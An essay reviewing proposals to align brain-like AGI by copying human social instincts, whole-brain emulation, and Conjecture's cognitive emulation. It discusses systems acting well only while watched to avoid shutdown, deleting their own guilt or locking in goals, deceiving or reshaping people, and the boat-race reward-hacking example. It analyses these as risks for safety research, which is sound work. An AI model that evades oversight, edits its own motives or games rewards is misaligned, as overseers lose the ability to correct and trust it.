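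In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) used atlases that sort mouse neurons into types by the genes they use. The cortex, cerebellum and striatum contain most of the neurons but relatively few types, which repeat from place to place. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain far fewer neurons but many more types.

Chen and Macosko describe the difference with a power law, in which the number of types in a region of *N* neurons is proportional to *N*^*k*. They estimate that *k* is below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem. If the values were 0.2 and 1.2, for example, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types in the learning subsystem and about 16 times as many in the steering subsystem. This makes sense if evolution enlarged the learning subsystem by repeating a general-purpose design but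 had to add new parts to the steering subsystem for each new job.

However, the paper is a review that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, and it isn't independent support for Byrnes, because Chen and Macosko thank him for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing. Their data on cell types come from several large projects and are much more reliable than their interpretation. One of their examples is swallowing, which needs a dedicated circuit to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. A brainstem full of such circuits would have many types of neuron whether or not it also supplied the motives behind friendship.

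Stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itch or a state resembling loneliness. Chen and Macosko also cite case studies of people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. But triggering a feeling from one place doesn't prove that it originates there, because the stimulated cells may activate other parts of the brain that produce it.

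Byrnes expects disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, who think that evolution builds specialised abilities into the brain, and from researchers who compare evolution to the pretraining of a network. If they are right, the cortex starts life with some content, perhaps including the beginnings of social concepts. That would do little to support the first premise, because engineers who start from random weights would leave out any inborn content along with the hypothalamus. Byrnes's conclusion requires only the weaker claim that human motives depend on something engineers can omit, and the existence of capable people with very little sympathy supports that claim better than any count of cells does.

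An Asterisk essay calls the theory "far from validated" in its details. The essay is by a supporter who proposed in 2016 that the brain has many built-in training signals, and who thinks testing Byrnes's theory would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

### Choosing the goals or copying their source

In *Two paths forward*, a later post in the series, Byrnes describes two ways of giving a brain-like AGI acceptable goals. In the first, controlled AGI, the designers decide what the system should want, such as to do whatever its supervisor asks, and try to make it want that. They would trust the system because they know its goals. In the second, social-instinct AGI, the designers work out how the human steering subsystem produces compassion and a sense of fairness, build a version of it into the system, and let the system's particular goals develop from there. Their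 trust would depend on knowing where those goals came from.

Byrnes recommends research on both social instincts and controlled AGI, partly because designers could combine the two approaches. He is somewhat more optimistic about social instincts because humans are evidence that they can lead to good behaviour, whereas nothing in nature shows that controlled AGI is possible.

To build a controlled AGI, designers would need a way to find out what its goals are. Today's developers can train a system, watch what it does and, if they don't like the result, switch it off and change the reward. Byrnes thinks this will work well until a system can plan around its developers. If its goals conflict with theirs, it might behave well while they watch so that they don't switch it off. Reading the system's internal activity could help, but he doubts it would be enough. A learned model of the world might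 have millions of unlabelled parts, some impossible to put into words, and the parts would keep changing as the system learned. A company that stopped its system every day to examine it might lose out to a competitor that didn't.

The weakness of a social-instinct AGI is that its behavior would be hard to predict. If it resembled people in every respect, designers could study people to learn how it would behave, but Byrnes thinks it will certainly differ in some. It probably won't grow up in a human body, it may simulate ten times as many neurons as a person has, and neuroscientists may reproduce only the main parts of human instincts. Because of these differences, designers would need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce a moral outlook, and nobody has one.

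A child's response to kindness depends on instincts that a wolf lacks, and that an AGI would also lack unless someone built them in. Some people suggest skipping the instincts and raising the AGI in a loving family, but Byrnes points out that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, sometimes with terrible injuries as a result. Even with the right instincts, the effects of an upbringing might wear off, because a system that keeps learning will adapt to the world it ends up in, as grown children do when they move away from home.

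Raising an AGI through conversation with people could also be slow. Byrnes suggests that a brain-like system might run at 1,000 times human speed, so 20 years of experience would take about a week. If its upbringing included 5,000 hours of conversation at human speed, those hours would take about 208 days. Ten copies could talk to ten people at once and pool what they learned, which would cut the time to about three weeks, still three times as long as the rest of the training. Developers in a hurry would be tempted to leave the conversations out. Byrnes wonders whether an AGI could learn mostly by watching people on video, which developers can speed up.

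### Living with human motives at inhuman speed

The second premise is that people know how to live with human motives. Human motives have also led to wars, which is why Mineault and colleagues would copy only selected traits. Byrnes agrees, and would leave out schadenfreude and the urge to provoke. He thinks the circuits for cruelty and compassion are probably separable, though removing one could have side effects. He also thinks other good and bad instincts may be inseparable.

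This is sensible advice, but it weakens the argument it is meant to improve. People have long experience of one another, but only with the whole mixture of human feelings. Nobody has lived with a person who felt twice the normal sympathy and no anger, and such a person might be very hard to predict. The more designers edit the template, the more they have to rely on theory instead of experience.

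Sympathy on its own could be dangerous in a powerful system. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that a system rewarded only for other people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin. In people, the desire for approval counteracts this by leading them to respect what others want and take pride in following norms. Designers would also have to make the system sympathize with the right beings. Otherwise, it might care about people as little as people care about bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

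It isn't clear that pride and approval would restrain a system far more powerful than the people around it. Byrnes has gone back and forth on this, and presents the question as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks people are honest partly because they can imagine being caught, and notes that people with unchecked power over others often start behaving badly. A much more intelligent system might invent lies that no one could discover. If it still wanted admiration, it could alter people's brains to make them adore it.

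The optimist replies that some people try to live up to the standards of Jesus or even a cartoon character, whose approval they can't win by brainwashing. The optimist also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years, as someone who had great power and remained fairly humble. If people's pride does need occasional contact with others who might catch their lies or misdeeds, engineers might be able to change that. The disagreement is about whether human decency would last without any outside check. History can't settle it, because even dictators have had to sleep, grow old and depend on other people.

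Three differences between software and people make this more serious. The first is speed. A system running at 1,000 times human speed would have about 2.7 years of thinking time each day, or about 19 years between the meetings of a committee that supervised it weekly. Institutions such as courts and elections are also designed for people who think at about the same speed.

Copying a system also removes the safeguard of independent judgment. Suppose a company requires three signatures on large payments, and one person in 20 would sign a fraudulent one. If three people decide independently, all three will sign about once in 8,000 cases (1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20). If three copies of one system decide instead, and that system also has a 1 in 20 chance of signing, the copies will probably all sign or all refuse, so the chance that all three sign is close to 1 in 20. Motives that are tolerable in a varied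 population could therefore be much more dangerous in a thousand identical copies.

The third difference is that a brain-like system may be able to edit its own code. A person who resolves to care only about money will probably still feel guilty now and then, but such a system might delete the source of its guilt. Byrnes also worries that it might make permanent whatever goals it happened to have early in training. Competition could push owners to make similar changes, since a generous system may earn them less money than a ruthless one.

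### Copying a whole person

Whole-brain emulation avoids Byrnes's objection to the first premise, because a faithful copy would have the original's hypothalamus and brainstem as well as the cortex. It would also inherit the effects of the original's upbringing in a human family. Its makers could choose to copy someone with a long record of honesty, and ask the copy what it thought of a plan. They wouldn't have to write a reward function, because they would have copied one without understanding it. This is the strongest argument for emulation as a safer route to advanced AI, and it adds to Bostrom's argument that people could use their ordinary understanding of other minds to predict what an emulation would do.

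But the copy would have the advantages of software from the start, and nobody knows how an honest person would behave after living through what felt like a century, running at high speed and with no equals. An emulation is also a file, so a thief could run thousands of copies or alter it until it obeyed. Its safety would therefore depend on computer security and the motives of whoever owned the hardware, as well as the character of the person copied.

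Bostrom has also warned that research towards emulation might first produce powerful systems based on partial knowledge of the brain, which would be neither faithful copies of anyone nor designed to be safe. Byrnes's account suggests how this could happen. In *“Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” series just finished* (2022), he says that understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI is "dramatically easier" than understanding the brain, and compares the easier task to knowing how to train a convolutional network. An engineer can train one without being able to explain what a single unit in it does. Similarly, someone could copy the cortex's method of learning without knowing how any person's cortex represents justice.

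If Chen and Macosko are right about cell types, the cortex would also be easier to understand than the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its few designs repeat throughout, so what researchers learn in one patch would help them with the rest. They would have to study the hypothalamus and brainstem one small group of cells at a time. Researchers who mapped the whole brain could therefore understand how people learn years before they understood why people care about each other.

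Emulation would be the safer route only if its supporters could finish the copy before someone used partial knowledge of the brain. A scan alone would reveal little, but researchers would also have to learn how synapses change with experience, which an AI company might want to know. But AI companies already have training methods that work very well, so partial knowledge of the cortex would add less to their systems now than it might have when Bostrom wrote in 2014. Researchers could also reduce the risk by studying the steering subsystem first.

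Emulation also raises moral problems. A simulation that reproduced everything a person's brain does might be able to suffer, and there would be no agreed way to find out. The first attempts would almost certainly be faulty. Engineers would have to run a damaged mind, stop it, change a setting and run it again, perhaps thousands of times. The person who agreed to the scan could not really consent for the copy, which might wake up confused or in pain and want the experiment to end. Silencing parts of a faithful copy to test how it works would resemble experimental brain surgery.

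The problem also arises for systems that are not emulations. In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes says he expects brain-like AGI to be conscious even if its makers try to prevent it. He cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Can't Unbirth A Child* as an example of the case against making conscious machines before people know what they are doing. He also predicts that many people will care about such systems and want to give them rights, whatever philosophers conclude, especially if the systems are charming and have animated faces.

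This creates a conflict within the hopeful argument. Controlling a system means being able to stop it, inspect it, edit its motives and delete it. The more faithfully a system copies a person, the harder it is to justify doing any of these things. A perfect emulation might be entirely trustworthy, but its makers would have to ask for its cooperation, as they would a colleague's, and accept that it might refuse.

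### Copying human reasoning without a brain

In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the AI company Conjecture proposed a way to get some of the benefits without copying anyone's brain. It aimed to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". Such a system would reason in human-like steps, and its makers could predict its abilities and limits. Conjecture considered this far simpler than giving an AGI the right goals, and a useful step towards doing so.

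According to *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, a cognitive emulation would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture wanted its building blocks to be understandable. They allowed for a part that nobody understood, which they called "Magic", as long as it was small enough for people to put limits on what the system might do.

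Suppose a system reviews contracts. An ordinary language model reads the contract and gives a verdict. A cognitive emulation might list the clauses, look up the relevant law, compare each clause with it, and then write the verdict using only the results of those steps. A lawyer could check each step, and if no step could send messages or write programs, the system couldn't begin to do either. Under this proposal, the system would therefore need to match people in its reasoning steps. It wouldn't need to match their brain activity or motives, because the limits are supposed to hold whatever the system might want.

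If a large language model carries out a step, such as comparing the clauses, most of the reasoning still takes place inside a network that nobody fully understands. Smaller steps would help, but a system limited to very small steps might be no more useful than ordinary software. People also can't describe how they do many of the things they are best at, such as judging whether a client is lying, so those abilities are hard to write down as steps to copy.

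Critics raised more practical objections. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* argued that Conjecture would have to keep such a system private, so outsiders would have to take its safety on trust, much as they do with other companies' systems. It added that news of a successful design would encourage others to copy it with less caution, and that the proposal might be "just another horse entering the race". One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Cognitive Emulation* complained that the proposal had no connection to other safety research, and so would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another saw its difference from other approaches as an advantage, since nobody yet knew how to solve the problem.

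Five months later, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) described the idea as AI that emulates "trusted, human reasoning", with examples ranging from writing an email to designing a spaceship. The leading companies didn't take it up. Three years later, the strongest systems still come from training very large networks, with far more "Magic" inside them than Leahy and Alfour wanted to allow. This suggests the commenter was right about how much depended on Conjecture's own success, though it doesn't show that the idea was wrong.

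### Whether brain research helps capability more than safety

Brain research could make AI more powerful faster than it makes AI safer. DeepMind's 2013 program that learned to play Atari games already drew partly on how the hippocampus replays past experience and on dopamine's role in learning. If neuroscientists discovered how a child learns language from so few words, AI companies could use the discovery immediately, but a discovery about guilt might go unused for a long time before anyone wanted it.

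The opposing argument is that AI has already taken most of what it needed from neuroscience. Asterisk divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that engineers have largely mastered the first two. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in 2019 that simple methods with huge amounts of computing outperform hand-made designs, including those modelled on the brain. AI researchers least understand which training signals to use, and supplying those signals is the steering subsystem's main role in the brain. Research on that subsystem could improve safety more than capability, because it is about what a system pursues.

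The division isn't clean, however. Curiosity is a training signal, and Byrnes thinks an AGI couldn't get started without something like it. A better understanding of why babies attend to faces and voices might speed up learning as well as encourage sympathy. Byrnes still wants the safety work done early, because he thinks the longer people have a solution before they need it, the better. He points out that Enrico Fermi devised control rods before he built the first nuclear reactor. He thinks researchers should prioritise the social instincts and what he calls reward function design, the study of which rewards produce which motives. Reinforcement learning researchers have always paid more attention to maximising rewards than to choosing them.

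How much this matters depends on what future systems will be like. The strongest systems today are large language models, which companies don't train on brain data. Asterisk concedes that if such models are enough to reach AGI, Byrnes's theory has little bearing on AI safety. Byrnes doubts that they are enough. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that language models get most of their ability by imitating people, which also makes them fairly good at following instructions as intended, and that neither benefit will carry over to brain-like AGI. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years but says it could come sooner or later. Many AI researchers disagree with him about the limits of language models, and he has no experiment that could prove them wrong.

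If they are right, brain research will neither speed up AI capability much nor do much to make AI safe. Choosing a reward function is also a problem for companies that train language models by reinforcement learning, and the more they use this method, the more the choice matters. Chen and Macosko give the example of an AI system that was supposed to learn to win a boat race. It learned to score more points by driving in circles and collecting power-ups, and never finished the course.
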